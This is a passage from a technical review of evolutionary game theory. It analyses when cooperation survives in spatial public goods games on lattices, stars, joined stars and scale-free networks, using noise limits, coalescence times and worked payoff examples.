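2. The new cooperator earns only 1, so it may soon switch back.
3. Until it does, the third member of its triangle is a defector with two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b.
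4. If b is below 1.5, that defector earns less than 3 and may also copy the original cooperator. The new triangle then consists entirely of cooperators and can repeat the process.

A high clustering coefficient does not guarantee that cooperators survive as K goes to zero. Szabó and colleagues also tested a lattice of four-player cliques in which each player has one link outside its clique. Cooperators die out on this lattice as K goes to zero, even though its clustering coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the kagome lattice. They suggest that cooperators survive in this limit only if overlapping triangles extend across the whole network.

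Szolnoki and colleagues argue that in public goods games, groups make up for the triangles missing from the network. On a square lattice, a player's four neighbours have no links with one another, but they all share the pool that the player organises, so a contribution to it by one of them raises the payoffs of the other three. The game therefore links players who are not neighbours, although players still copy only their neighbours.

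A small example shows how such links help. A border between cooperators and defectors advances one player at a time, which leaves notches. Suppose two cooperators have advanced past a straight border, with one defector in the gap between them. That defector now has three cooperating neighbours, as does the cooperator directly behind it.

- If players earn only from their own games, the defector earns 3r/5 and the cooperator 4r/5 − 1. The cooperator is ahead only when r exceeds 5.
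- If they earn from all five games, the defector receives 11 shares and the cooperator 22, because the cooperator also gains from the two who advanced diagonally in front of it. It is ahead once r exceeds 25/11, or 2.27.

When games are played in pairs, the cooperator needs r above 2, which is again the group size. The defector therefore wins the notch throughout the dilemma, both with pairs and with own-game payoffs.

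Simulations with own-game payoffs support this explanation, because they keep groups of five but remove the links between players who are not neighbours. *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation* (Guan, Wu and Wang, 2007) reports simulations of 10,000 players on a square lattice. At K = 0.01, cooperators died out below r = 5 and took over above it. At r = 4.8, their share rose and then fell as K increased, as it does with pairs.

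The effect can also be seen at moderate noise. Perc (2017), in *High-performance parallel computing in the classroom using the public goods game*, found that cooperators survive above r = 3.744 when players earn from all five games and K = 0.5. Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, found a threshold of 4.526 when players earn only from their own games and K = 0.1. The noise is the same relative to payoffs, because the sum over five games is about five times as large. Szabó and Hauert used own-game payoffs to speed up their simulations and expected only minor changes. Their players also bore a small cost for switching strategy, so the payoff convention may not explain the whole gap.

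### Exact thresholds at the two extremes

Most of these boundaries come from simulation. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, derived some of them for random regular graphs with own-game payoffs. Their method refines pair approximation by grouping players by strategy and number of cooperating neighbours, which gives ten types when everyone has four neighbours, and following the share of each type. It assumes an infinite network without loops. They checked it against simulations with 100,000 players.

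When K is very large, copying is almost neutral, with a small bias proportional to the payoff difference. Neutral copying quickly settles into a steady pattern for any given share of cooperators, and the bias then slowly changes that share. In the steady pattern, a linked cooperator and defector have, on average, the same number of cooperating neighbours, so their average payoffs differ only by r/5 − 1, the net return on the cooperator's own contribution. Whatever the current share of cooperators, it falls when r is below 5 and rises when r is above 5, so no mixture can last.

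At K = 0 the calculation uses only whole numbers. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns r(m + 1)/5 − 1, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns rn/5. The cooperator copies the defector if

n − m − 1 + 5/r > 0.

Since n − m − 1 is a whole number, changing r can reverse this comparison only when 5/r passes a whole number. The copying rules, and therefore the outcome, can change only at r = 5, 5/2, 5/3 and so on.

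| Synergy factor r | A cooperator beats a neighbouring defector if it has | Outcome at K = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.67 | No arrangement is enough | Defectors only |
| 1.67 to 2.5 | At least two more cooperating neighbours | Defectors only |
| 2.5 to 5 | At least one more cooperating neighbour | Mixture |
| Above 5 | At least as many cooperating neighbours | Cooperators with a few defectors |

In the simulations, the share of cooperators jumped at r = 2.5 and r = 5 and was constant elsewhere. The jumps come from counting neighbours under a copying rule that allows no errors. With any noise, copying probabilities change smoothly with r.

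When players earn from all their games, the same argument applies with up to 25 shares, and the possible jumps lie much closer together, at r = 25/n for whole numbers n. The boundary at very large noise is still r = 5.

### Defectors that never quite disappear

Surprisingly, defectors survive above r = 5 in the noiseless game, even though a contributor gets back more than it puts in. A lone defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 4r/5. Each of those cooperators has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4r/5 − 1. The defector earns 1 more whatever the value of r, so a neighbour eventually copies it.

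Two defectors are now side by side, each with three cooperating neighbours and a payoff of 3r/5. The cooperators around them still earn 4r/5 − 1, which is more when r is above 5, so one of the defectors switches to cooperation and leaves the other on its own. At r = 6, for example, a lone defector earns 4.8 and its neighbours earn 3.8, but when two defectors are adjacent, each earns 3.6 and their cooperating neighbours still earn 3.8.

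The cluster alternates between one and two defectors forever. When there are two, either may switch to cooperation, so the cluster also wanders through the network, which Takiguchi and Nemoto compare to an inchworm's movement. When two clusters meet, they can merge and shrink back to one. The fraction of defectors falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, until a single cluster remains. On a finite graph, this takes time proportional to N. On an infinite tree, two wandering clusters may never meet, and a positive fraction of defectors remains.

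Noise removes lone defectors by making them sometimes copy cooperators that earn less. If the cooperator earns 1 less, the defector copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/K)), where K is the noise level. This probability is 12% at K = 0.5 and 0.005% at K = 0.1.

When players collect payoffs from all their games, wandering clusters of defectors exist for r between 6.25 and 8.33. Above that range, even a lone defector loses to its neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues had classified the range with wandering clusters as full cooperation on the square lattice at K = 0. The difference matters little in practice, because a fraction of defectors that falls as 1/t is hard to tell from zero after 100,000 rounds.

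### Zero noise and almost zero noise

The results for random regular graphs seem to conflict. In the own-game version, Takiguchi and Nemoto found that cooperators survive from r = 2.5 at K = 0. In the two-player game of Vukov and colleagues, cooperators vanish as K approaches zero. Yet without noise, the two-player game with b between 1 and 1.5 has the same rule as the own-game version with r between 2.5 and 5. In both, a cooperator beats a neighbouring defector only if the cooperator has more cooperating neighbours.

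The likely explanation is that K = 0 differs from a very small K. For example, suppose a random graph with r = 3 contains a long loop of cooperators surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 0.8, while each defector next to the loop has one and earns 0.6. At K = 0, no cooperator in the loop copies a defector, so the loop lasts forever.

With noise, a member will eventually make that mistake. At K = 0.1 it does so in 12% of its comparisons with a defector. The new defector then sits between two cooperators and earns 1.2, while each of those cooperators has lost a supporter and earns 0.2. Defection can now spread around the loop from there. This suggests that some of the cooperation at K = 0 depends on nobody ever making a mistake, which no real population could achieve.

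Short loops make things worse for cooperators. On the square lattice, a 2 × 2 block of cooperators can lose members even at K = 0. If a defector beside the block becomes a cooperator, the defector next to that newcomer gains a second cooperating neighbour. At r = 3, that defector earns 1.2, more than the 0.8 earned by the block member beside it. Vukov and colleagues also found that loops longer than triangles reduce cooperation. Among their four-neighbour networks, a random graph without triangles is best for cooperation once K exceeds about 0.4, while a random graph made of triangles that share single players is best at low noise.

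### What phase transitions add

Near the lower threshold, the lattice contains a few isolated colonies of cooperators. Szabó and Hauert describe how these colonies wander, merge, split and die out. Cooperation cannot return once all of them are gone.

Physicists know this pattern from directed percolation, a standard model of things that spread between neighbouring sites and may die out for good, such as an infection. Many systems with different rules behave in the same way close to extinction, and physicists say that they belong to one universality class. For directed percolation in two dimensions, the density of survivors falls to zero as

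(r − r_c)^0.584,

where r_c is the threshold. Perc measured an exponent of 0.56 ± 0.02 for the game with payoffs from all five groups, and Szabó and Hauert measured 0.55 ± 0.03 for own-game payoffs. The payoff convention changes the threshold considerably, but has no clear effect on the exponent. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, found the same class in a two-player game, at both the extinction of cooperators and the extinction of defectors, and Hauert reports the same for both ends of the mixture in the public goods game.

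The exponent means that cooperation collapses steeply. Near the threshold, the density of cooperators halves when r has moved about 70% of the remaining distance to r_c, and the other half disappears over the last 30%. On random regular graphs, Vukov and colleagues instead found a linear decline, so the density halves when r has moved half the distance. The decline is linear because random graphs have no spatial dimension, and colonies with a common origin do not repeatedly meet.

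Near a directed percolation threshold, random fluctuations are large compared with the small number of surviving cooperators, so cooperators can die out by chance on a small lattice. Perc found that a lattice of 128 by 128 players distorts both transitions. A threshold estimated from a small simulation may therefore depend on the size of the lattice as well as the game.

These long-range fluctuations also explain why pair approximation works poorly here. For the own-game version at K = 0.1, it predicts that cooperators survive above r = 2.69, but the measured threshold is 4.53. For the two-player game on random regular graphs, Vukov and colleagues needed an approximation based on clusters of 11 players to reproduce the disappearance of cooperation at low noise.

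### Do simulations and theory answer different questions?

Wang and colleagues call mathematical theory and simulation complementary, while Roca and colleagues consider the weak and strong selection limits incomparable. There is a good case for keeping the two approaches separate, because they define survival differently. On the square lattice at r = 4.5 and K = 0.5, r is below the weak-selection threshold of 5, so the theory predicts defection, yet cooperators persist for as long as anyone has run the simulation.

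The two approaches agree when noise is high. Javarone and Battiston found that populations reached a uniform state for K of about 10 or more, with r = 5 separating the values that favour defection from those that favour cooperation. Takiguchi and Nemoto derived the same boundary for their mixture of types at large noise. The weak-selection threshold therefore applies at one end of the phase diagram, and it predicts the outcome well until the strategies begin to coexist.

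The theory cannot predict where the mixture begins or which networks sustain it. Under pairwise comparison, for example, large kagome and square lattices have the same weak-selection threshold but differ sharply at low noise in the two-player game.

A small minority of players who respond to payoffs can move a population out of the weak-selection regime. Javarone and Battiston mixed players who copy by coin flip with players who respond to payoffs at K = 0.5. A lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors appeared once about 3% of the population responded to payoffs. The coin flippers favour neither strategy, so all the selection comes from the players who respond to payoffs.

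## Stars and other uneven networks under weak selection

On most real networks some players have a handful of links and others have dozens, so the exact thresholds for regular graphs do not apply. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact condition for the donation game on any network under weak selection, and Wang and Su extended it to public goods games. In these results, public goods games look much more favourable to cooperation than donation games. On a star, the public goods game favours cooperation above r = 4, while the donation game does not favour it however large the benefit. Much of this contrast disappears if one also considers the r above which contributing raises the contributor's own payoff.

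### A coalescence time for every pair

Like Chen, Allen and colleagues trace copying backwards, but they treat each pair of players separately. Let τ(i, j) be the coalescence time of players i and j, which is zero if i and j are the same player. Otherwise, after one unit of time, one of the two histories has moved to a random neighbour, and it is equally likely to be either of them. This gives

τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × [average of τ(l, j) over i's neighbours l] + ½ × [average of τ(i, l) over j's neighbours l].

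There is one such equation for each pair, and all of them are linear, so a computer can solve them exactly.

For the donation game the answer needs only three averages of these times. Let t(n) be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a walk of n steps, where well-connected players are more likely to be the starting point because others copy them more often. With payoffs averaged over neighbours and death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

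b/c > t(2) / [t(3) − t(1)],

provided that t(3) is larger than t(1). A cooperator competes with players two steps away, so t(2) measures how different the competitors' strategies are, and with them the costs they pay. The cooperator's own helpers are one step away and its competitor's helpers are three steps away. The gap between t(3) and t(1) therefore measures how many more cooperators help it than help its competitor. On a regular graph the formula reduces to Chen's threshold.

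If t(3) is smaller than t(1), the critical ratio is negative, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Selection can then favour spite, where players give up some of their own payoff to harm their neighbours. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* that the ratio is −(N − 1) on a network where all N players are linked to each other.

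At the other extreme, Allen and colleagues consider networks whose links have different weights, so that some neighbours interact and copy one another more than others do. If every player has a much stronger link to one partner than to anyone else, the critical ratio falls towards 1. Selection then favours almost any help that gives the recipient more than the helper gives up.

### Adding the public goods game

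The neutral copying history does not depend on the game, so extending the method to another game only requires new payoffs. Wang and colleagues point out that the public goods game is a convenient case because its payoffs are sums of contributions. Multiplying them by a player's strategy gives products of at most two strategies, so pairwise coalescence times are enough. More complicated games can require the times at which three histories meet.

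On an uneven network, contributions to a small group return more to each member than contributions to a large one. Let w(i, m) be the sum of 1/(group size) over all the groups that i and m share, divided by the number of games i plays. Player i's average payoff is then rc times the sum of w(i, m) over all cooperators m, minus c if i cooperates. When i competes with j, the pools give i an advantage of

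A(i, j) = sum over all players m of w(i, m) × [τ(j, m) − τ(i, m)].

A contribution from m counts in i's favour if m's history meets i's sooner than it meets j's, because m is then more likely to share i's strategy. The critical synergy factor is

r* = (average of τ(i, j)) / (average of A(i, j)).

Both averages are taken over pairs of players that compete. Under pairwise comparison, these are the two ends of a one-step walk, and under death-birth updating, the two ends of a two-step walk. Neighbours also compete under birth-death updating, but the coalescence times are different because a player with few neighbours passes its strategy to each of them more often.

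### The star

A star has one hub and n leaves, and each leaf is linked only to the hub. By symmetry it has only two coalescence times to find. If both histories are at leaves, whichever moves goes to the hub, so

τ(leaf, leaf) = 1 + τ(hub, leaf).

If one history is at the hub and the other at a leaf, half the time the leaf's history moves to the hub and they meet. Half the time the hub's history moves to a random leaf, which is a different leaf with probability (n − 1)/n. This gives

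τ(hub, leaf) = 1 + [(n − 1)/(2n)] × τ(leaf, leaf).

The solution is

- τ(hub, leaf) = (3n − 1)/(n + 1);
- τ(leaf, leaf) = 4n/(n + 1).

With nine leaves these are 2.6 and 3.6.

Under death-birth updating, the hub always replaces a leaf that dies, because it is the leaf's only neighbour. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, so payoffs matter only in comparisons between leaves. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's pool. Each leaf also has its own pool with the hub, where a cooperating leaf gets back half of what its contribution produces. In the formula, A(leaf, leaf) is therefore τ(leaf, leaf)/4, so the coalescence time cancels and r* is exactly 4 for any number of leaves.

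Wang and Su explain the threshold of 4 as two groups times two players. A cooperating leaf pays c in each of two groups, and the only return it gets that a defecting leaf doesn't is rc/2 from the group of two. It therefore earns more than a defecting leaf when r/2 > 2. This difference doesn't depend on what the others do, so the threshold on the star holds at any selection strength, as it does for a long row of cooperators on a ring.

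Under pairwise comparison the hub competes with a leaf, and the sums are longer. The table gives them for a star with nine leaves. The weight is τ(leaf, m) − τ(hub, m), and the shares are the w(i, m) defined above.

| Contributor m | Weight | Share that reaches the hub | Share that reaches the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub | 2.6 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| The leaf itself | −2.6 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Each of the eight other leaves | 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

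Multiplying weights by shares and adding up gives 1.52 for the hub and 0.40 for the leaf, a difference of 1.12 for each unit of r. The cost of contributing counts 2.6 for each of the two, or 5.2. Cooperation therefore needs r > 5.2/1.12, which is 4.64. For n leaves the threshold is

r* = 4(3n − 1)(n + 1) / [(3n + 1)(n − 1)],

which falls to 4 as n grows. The birth-death threshold also approaches 4, from 4.87 at nine leaves.

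### Contributing already pays at r = 4

Wang and Su conclude that stars are particularly good for cooperation in public goods games. They compare the star's threshold of 4 with the death-birth threshold of 5.79 on a large square lattice where each player has eight neighbours. The comparison leaves out the point at which contributing becomes profitable in itself.

Because a contributor gets back r/G of each unit, it gains over all its games if r times the average of 1/G is more than 1. On the lattice every group has nine members, so contributing costs the contributor something until r reaches 9, and selection favours it from 5.79. A leaf of a star belongs to one group of 2 and one of n + 1, and it gains by contributing when

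r > 4(n + 1)/(n + 3).

In a star with nine leaves, a leaf gains from its own contributions when r exceeds 3.33, and this threshold approaches 4 as the star grows. The hub's threshold is lower because most of its groups have only two members. It is 2.17 with nine leaves and approaches 2 in a large star.

At r = 4, every player on a star of any finite size gains by contributing. With nine leaves and r = 3.8, all ten players still gain by contributing, whatever the others do, yet selection disfavours it. When payoffs are averaged, selection on the star never favours cooperation that lowers the cooperator's own payoff, whereas on the lattice it does so over a wide range of r.

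The star's effect is also weak. McAvoy and Allen (2021), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, warn that a critical ratio provides only part of the story when one compares networks. The threshold marks where the fixation probability crosses 1/N, but does not fix how steeply it rises after that. For the star under death-birth, with averaged payoffs and c = 1, the coalescence times give a fixation probability of about

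1/N + δ × (r/4 − 1) × (n − 1)/(n + 1)².

The table compares a star of 100 players with a 10 by 10 lattice whose edges wrap around, at r = 8 and δ = 0.01.

| Network of 100 players | r* under death-birth | Fixation probability at r = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 1.01% |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 6.41 | 1.12% |

The lattice has a higher threshold than the star and gives cooperators twelve times the boost. A leaf on the star can copy only the hub, so selection acts only when the hub dies, which is one death in a hundred.

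### Average or accumulated payoffs

Adding payoffs instead of averaging them can change r* greatly on an uneven network, because a hub can then gain or lose much more than its neighbours.

With accumulated payoffs, the threshold of a large star under pairwise comparison falls from 4 to 3/2. The reason can be worked out from the coalescence times, which are 3 for the hub and a leaf and 4 for two leaves when n is large. The hub plays about n games in groups of two, and a leaf's payoff is tiny by comparison, so only the hub's payoff influences copying. In each of those games, the hub's own contribution brings it r/2 − 1, and a cooperating leaf brings it r/2. The first amount counts with weight 3, the time that separates the hub from the leaf it competes with. The second counts with weight 4 − 3 = 1, because other leaves are somewhat more likely to share the hub's strategy than that leaf's. Cooperation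 needs

3(r/2 − 1) + r/2 > 0,

or r > 3/2. At r between 3/2 and 2, neither the hub nor any leaf gains by contributing, so here the star helps cooperation inside the dilemma. The mechanism is that leaves copy the hub, and a cooperating hub then profits from the cooperation it has spread.

Under death-birth updating, the threshold on the star stays at 4 because the hub's payoff has no effect and each leaf plays two games.

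Whether to accumulate or average payoffs depends on what payoff represents. Wang and Su call accumulation more intuitive for real systems, where gains from different groups physically add up, but they use the average because it keeps payoffs on one scale. Accumulation also adds up costs. A hub with 100 leaves contributes c to each of 101 games, and the model assumes it has enough to do so.

### Joining the hubs

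In the donation game on a star, cooperating and defecting leaves receive the same help from the hub, so a cooperating leaf is worse off by the cost of cooperating, and the critical ratio is infinite. One known way to make it finite is to link the hubs of two stars. Wang and Su tried this in the public goods game. The table gives their thresholds for large numbers of leaves, and adds the r above which contributing raises the contributor's own payoff, for a leaf and for a hub. In a "ceiling fan", the leaves are linked in pairs, so each pair forms a triangle with the hub.

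| Network | Payoffs | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth | Birth-death | Contributing pays a leaf / a hub above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 / 2 |
| One star | Accumulated | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Two joined stars | Average | 2.67 | 1.82 | 4 | 4 / 2 |
| Two joined stars | Accumulated | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Many joined stars | Average | 2 | 1.33 | 4 | 4 / 2 |
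| Many joined stars | Accumulated | 1.33 | 1 | 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Ceiling fan | Average | 5.25 | 3.38 | 5.4 | 4.5 / 3 |
| Ceiling fan | Accumulated | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 / 3 |

Joined stars under death-birth updating are the most favourable case for cooperation in the table. With accumulated payoffs, the threshold is 1, so selection favours contributing as soon as the pool produces any surplus.

The coalescence times explain why. For two linked hubs with many leaves each, τ is about 5 between a hub and its own leaf, 6 between two leaves of the same hub and 2n between the two hubs. Each star therefore becomes uniform long before a strategy crosses from one to the other, leaving a star of cooperators to compete with a star of defectors. When the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub next to it has earned about r − 1 in each of its n games with its leaves, while the defecting leaves have earned almost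 nothing, so the cooperating hub has an advantage whenever r is above 1. With averaged payoffs, contests inside a mixed star, which favour defectors at low r, matter about as much as contests between stars, and the threshold is 1.82. With accumulated payoffs, the hub's total grows with n and outweighs everything else.

The accumulated death-birth threshold approaches its limit slowly. It is 1.54 with nine leaves on each of two hubs, and still 1.07 with 100 leaves on each.

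Triangles have the same effect in ceiling fans as in regular graphs. Linking a star's leaves in pairs raises the threshold for cooperation from 4 to 5.25 under pairwise comparison but lowers it to 3.38 under death-birth updating.

### Random, small-world and scale-free networks

These constructions are extreme, so Wang and Su also calculated r* for random networks of 100 players with averaged payoffs, using a thousand networks at each setting.

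- In random networks, where each possible link exists with the same probability, r* rises with that probability. More neighbours make cooperation harder, as on regular graphs.
- In small-world networks, as noted earlier, r* rises as triangles disappear, mainly under death-birth.
- In scale-free networks, each newcomer links to two existing players and prefers those with many links. As this preference strengthens, r* first falls slightly and then rises, so a moderate amount of unevenness is best.

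The patterns listed above do not hold under every payoff scheme and update rule. With accumulated payoffs and pairwise comparison, triangles make cooperation harder in the small-world networks. Under birth-death updating, the fall and rise in the scale-free networks does not appear.

Among sample networks with about four neighbours per player, cooperation needed the lowest r on the small-world network and the highest on the scale-free one. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold was 5.59 on a random network and 5.75 on a scale-free one, rising to 10.31 and 11.59 with about eight neighbours. A regular graph of 100 players needs 5.21 with four neighbours and 9.79 with eight, so unevenness made cooperation harder under this rule at both numbers of neighbours. Simulations on these networks agreed with the theory up to δ = 0.1 and departed from it modestly at δ = 0.25. Scale-free networks behave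 differently under much stronger selection.

### Every small network

With three to eight players, there are 12,111 different connected networks, and Wang and Su calculated the threshold on every one. With averaged payoffs they found:

| Game and rule | Threshold up to 30 | Above 30 | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, pairwise comparison | 98.64% | 1.31% | 0.05% |
| Public goods, death-birth | 99.12% | 0.83% | 0.05% |
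| Public goods, birth-death | 99.06% | 0.89% | 0.05% |
| Donation game, death-birth | 31.65% | 16.83% | 51.52% |
| Donation game, pairwise comparison and birth-death | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 0.05% consists of six networks, one for each population size, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. The ranking of the networks is also similar under pairwise comparison and death-birth updating in the public goods game, but quite different in the donation game. With accumulated payoffs the shares hardly change, although a handful of networks support cooperation in the donation game under pairwise comparison.

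Wang and Su conclude from this that public goods games have a "fundamental advantage" over pairwise games. They attribute it to what they call self-reciprocity, the part of a contribution that returns to the contributor.

The survey's categories are too generous to support the conclusion. No group in it has more than eight members, so every player gains by contributing once r exceeds 8, but the survey counts a threshold of 30 as relaxed. For example, a regular graph of eight players with five neighbours each has a threshold of 21 under pairwise comparison. At r = 21, a player who contributes 1 gets back 3.5. At any r between 6 and 21, selection disfavours contributing, even though the contributor gains from it. The survey still counts this network as supporting cooperation. It does the same for the smallest star, three players in a row. Everyone on that star gains by contributing above r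 = 2.4, but selection favours contributing only above 4 under death-birth and 8.57 under pairwise comparison.

The donation game has no such escape, because a cooperator in it always loses c. To see how much of the contrast comes from the returned share and how much from playing in groups, one can keep the games pairwise and give each link its own two-player pool. Under pairwise comparison with averaged payoffs, the coalescence equations imply t(2) = t(1) − 1 on every network, because no walk returns to its start in a single step. The donation game's critical ratio is then −t(1), which is negative on every network of any size and accounts for the row of zeros in the table. Replacing b with r/2 and c with 1 − r/2 turns the same condition into

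r > 2t(1)/[t(1) − 1],

which is finite on every network with three or more players, including the one where everyone is linked. It is also always above 2, the point at which contributing to a pool of two pays for itself. On a star with nine leaves, for instance, t(1) is 2.6 and the threshold is 3.25. So pairwise games would sweep the survey too if part of each contribution came back, and the groups are not what makes the difference there.

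The small size of the networks works against the donation game as well. On regular graphs it needs a population of more than 2k players, which with eight players allows at most three neighbours each. The share of networks that support it under death-birth rises with size:

| Players | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks where some b/c is enough | 0% | 17% | 29% | 38% | 46% | 49% |

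Zhang and colleagues report that the wheel, a ring of players all linked to one hub, has a negative critical ratio with up to eight players and a positive one with nine or more, so a survey that stops at eight players finds no wheel that can favour cooperation. They also cite a finding that about 70% of networks can favour cooperation in the donation game.

### The reply from the fully connected network

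Wang and Su anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the game may not be a social dilemma when r exceeds G, but argue that the returned share cannot explain their results on its own. They point to the fully connected network, where selection opposes contributing even when r exceeds N. They say the network has to separate the groups before players can "perceive" the benefit.

They are right that a returned share alone is not enough when players copy, and that selection can favour a different choice from self-interest. But separating the groups helps only modestly. In a large population where groups form at random, with no network, selection also favours contributing above r = G. The fully connected network fails because all its players share the same pools, which is unusual. In most of the survey, other networks restore the choice that a self-interested player would make anyway.

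A stricter test would be whether r* falls below the level at which a contributor's own share of the return covers the contribution. Large regular graphs and two joined stars pass under death-birth updating, and large stars pass under pairwise comparison if payoffs accumulate. Regular graphs always fail under pairwise comparison, and stars always fail when payoffs are averaged. Public goods games therefore have a real advantage in some settings, but it depends on the copying rule and the payoff convention much more than the survey suggests.

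### Four real networks

Wang and Su applied the theory to four networks from field data, under three copying rules and both payoff conventions. They divided r* by the average degree, because thresholds grow with it.

| Network | Players | r* divided by average degree |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances among tribes in the highlands of New Guinea | 16 | 1.83–2.33 |
| Seventh-grade students in Australia, linked by whom they would like to work with | 29 | 1.44–2.13 |
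| Feeding links among groups of species in the Florida everglades | 69 | 1.37–2.03 |
| Body contact among North American barn swallows | 17 | 1.58–2.24 |

The donation game does much worse. Its critical ratio is negative under some rules, and when positive, it is at least 8.9 times the average degree for the swallows, 17.4 times for the food web and 23.3 times for the tribes.

The tribes have 7.25 neighbours on average, so r* for the public goods game lies in a narrow but not low range, between about 13 and 17. At these values, a contributor in a group of average size would get back between 1.6 and 2 times its contribution. Wang and Su acknowledge that these networks do worse than regular graphs of the same average degree, and conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation.

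The model's meaning is also unclear on some of these networks. Links in the everglades network record who eats whom, and a group of species does not copy the strategy of its prey, so this network is better read as a test of the calculation on a realistic structure. Wang and Su also ran the calculation on six larger networks, of up to 643 nodes, and the public goods thresholds again changed little with the details of the model.

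### When total costs exceed total benefits

Accumulated payoffs on uneven networks can help cooperation, but they can also favour behaviour that makes the population as a whole poorer. In *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2020) study players who produce a good for their neighbours and keep none of it. They consider the donation game, where a producer pays c for each neighbour, and two other goods that cost the producer c only once. The neighbours split the benefit b of the first of these goods, such as a fixed amount of donated blood. Each neighbour gets the whole of b from the second, such as a well-kept park or open-source software.

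The three cases differ only in the units of b and c on a regular graph, but they have different thresholds on an uneven network. Their condition applies to nearly any copying rule and again comes from a system of linear equations.

McAvoy, Allen and Nowak prove that if producers pay a cost for each neighbour, producing can spread only when b exceeds c. It then raises total wealth and leaves even the poorest player with a positive payoff. If the cost is fixed, neither guarantee holds. Their main example is a "rich club", with a core of m players linked to everyone and n players linked only to the core. Under pairwise comparison, as n grows, the critical ratio approaches 4m − 1 for the good with a cost per neighbour and zero for the two goods with a fixed cost.

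Suppose a network has a core of 6 players and a periphery of 1,000, and a good costs 1 to produce and yields only 0.5, split among the producer's neighbours. Solving the coalescence equations gives a critical ratio of about 0.28, so weak selection favours producers. If everybody produces, each core player receives a sixth of the output of 1,000 others and ends with about 82, while each peripheral player receives almost nothing and ends with about −1. The whole population loses 503. The same mechanism lowers the star's threshold when payoffs accumulate. Peripheral players copy the core, and a producing core player collects from all those who have copied it. Its high payoff then leads others to produce, which makes them worse off.

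McAvoy, Allen and Nowak call this "harmful prosociality", because the poorest would be better off if nobody produced. It cannot happen in the public goods game when r is above 1. If everyone contributes, each player earns (r − 1)c from every group they belong to, so a hub can end up far richer than a leaf, but no player ends up worse off than if nobody had contributed.

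## Scale-free networks under strong selection

In Wang and Su's weak-selection calculations, scale-free networks, which have a few very well-connected hubs, support cooperation less than random networks do. Earlier simulations with strong selection had favoured scale-free networks. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2008), in *Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, reported that cooperators can survive on a scale-free network at less than half the synergy factor they need on a regular one. The two studies differ in selection strength and in how they count a well-connected player's costs and earnings, and the second difference explains more of the disagreement.

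### One cost per game or one cost per player

In the 2008 model, players have four neighbours on average and add up the payoffs from all their games. All players then update at once. Each looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earns more, copies it with probability

(neighbour's payoff − own payoff)/M,

where M is the largest payoff difference possible between the two. A player never copies a neighbour that earns less, so selection is strong in the sense that chance never reverses the direction of copying. The rule has no δ to turn down, because multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the probability unchanged.

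A hub with 99 neighbours plays 100 games, so its total contribution depends on whether the model fixes the cost per game or per player. With a fixed cost per game, a cooperator contributes c to each game, so a cooperating hub contributes 100c in total and a cooperator with one neighbour contributes 2c. With a fixed cost per player, every cooperator contributes c in total, split equally over its games, so the hub puts c/100 into each. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) gives taxes as an example of costs that add up, and contrasts them with a limited resource that a player has to share out.

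The two conventions give the same result on a regular graph, where the second divides every payoff by G and this doesn't affect copying under this rule, but they give different results on a scale-free network. Perc and colleagues report that with a fixed cost per player, cooperators survive on scale-free networks once r/G reaches about 0.3, where G is the average group size. For an average group of five, that is an r of about 1.5. The threshold on lattices is more than twice as high, and any r large enough for cooperators to survive on a regular network is large enough for them to take over a scale-free one.

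With a fixed cost per game, most of this advantage disappears. Halliday (2008) notes in *Diversity and Cooperation*, a commentary on the paper, that the tipping point is then at a similar r/G on both kinds of network.

### A cooperating hub and a defecting hub

Perc and colleagues attribute the hubs' advantage to the unequal size of contributions. In any single game, a cooperator earns less than a defector by only the amount it contributed to that game. When each cooperator has a fixed total to contribute, a hub splits it across many games and so contributes very little to each.

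In an example with two linked hubs, each with 18 leaves, a hub plays 20 games, which are its own, the other hub's and one centred on each of its leaves. Hub A and half of each hub's leaves cooperate, hub B and the remaining leaves defect, and r = 1.5 and c = 1. If each cooperator splits a fixed total cost c equally across its games, A contributes 0.05 to each game and a cooperating leaf contributes 0.5 to each of its two.

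| Summed payoff | Cost per game | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Hub A, at the start | 1.75 | 3.73 |
| Hub B, at the start | 8.25 | 4.06 |
| A's defecting leaves, at the start | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| Hub A, once all its leaves cooperate and all of B's defect | 8.50 | 7.11 |
| Hub B, at the same point | 1.50 | 0.68 |

B earns more than A at first under both conventions. It also earns more than its own leaves, so the leaves that cooperate copy it and stop contributing, and B loses most of its income. Santos, Santos and Pacheco call defectors "victims of their own success" for this reason. A's leaves copy A, and each new cooperator raises A's income. If A keeps cooperating long enough, it ends up earning far more than B, and B copies it.

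A is more likely to last that long with a cost per player than with a cost per game. With a cost per player, A's payoff starts only 0.33 below B's and 3.35 above that of its own defecting leaves. With a cost per game, it starts 6.5 below B's and 0.25 above that of those leaves. Once B's leaves have all defected, A needs only one cooperating leaf out of 18 to earn more than its defecting leaves if it pays per player, but ten if it pays per game. For very large hubs at this r, one leaf is still enough with a cost per player, while a cost per game requires about a third of the leaves.

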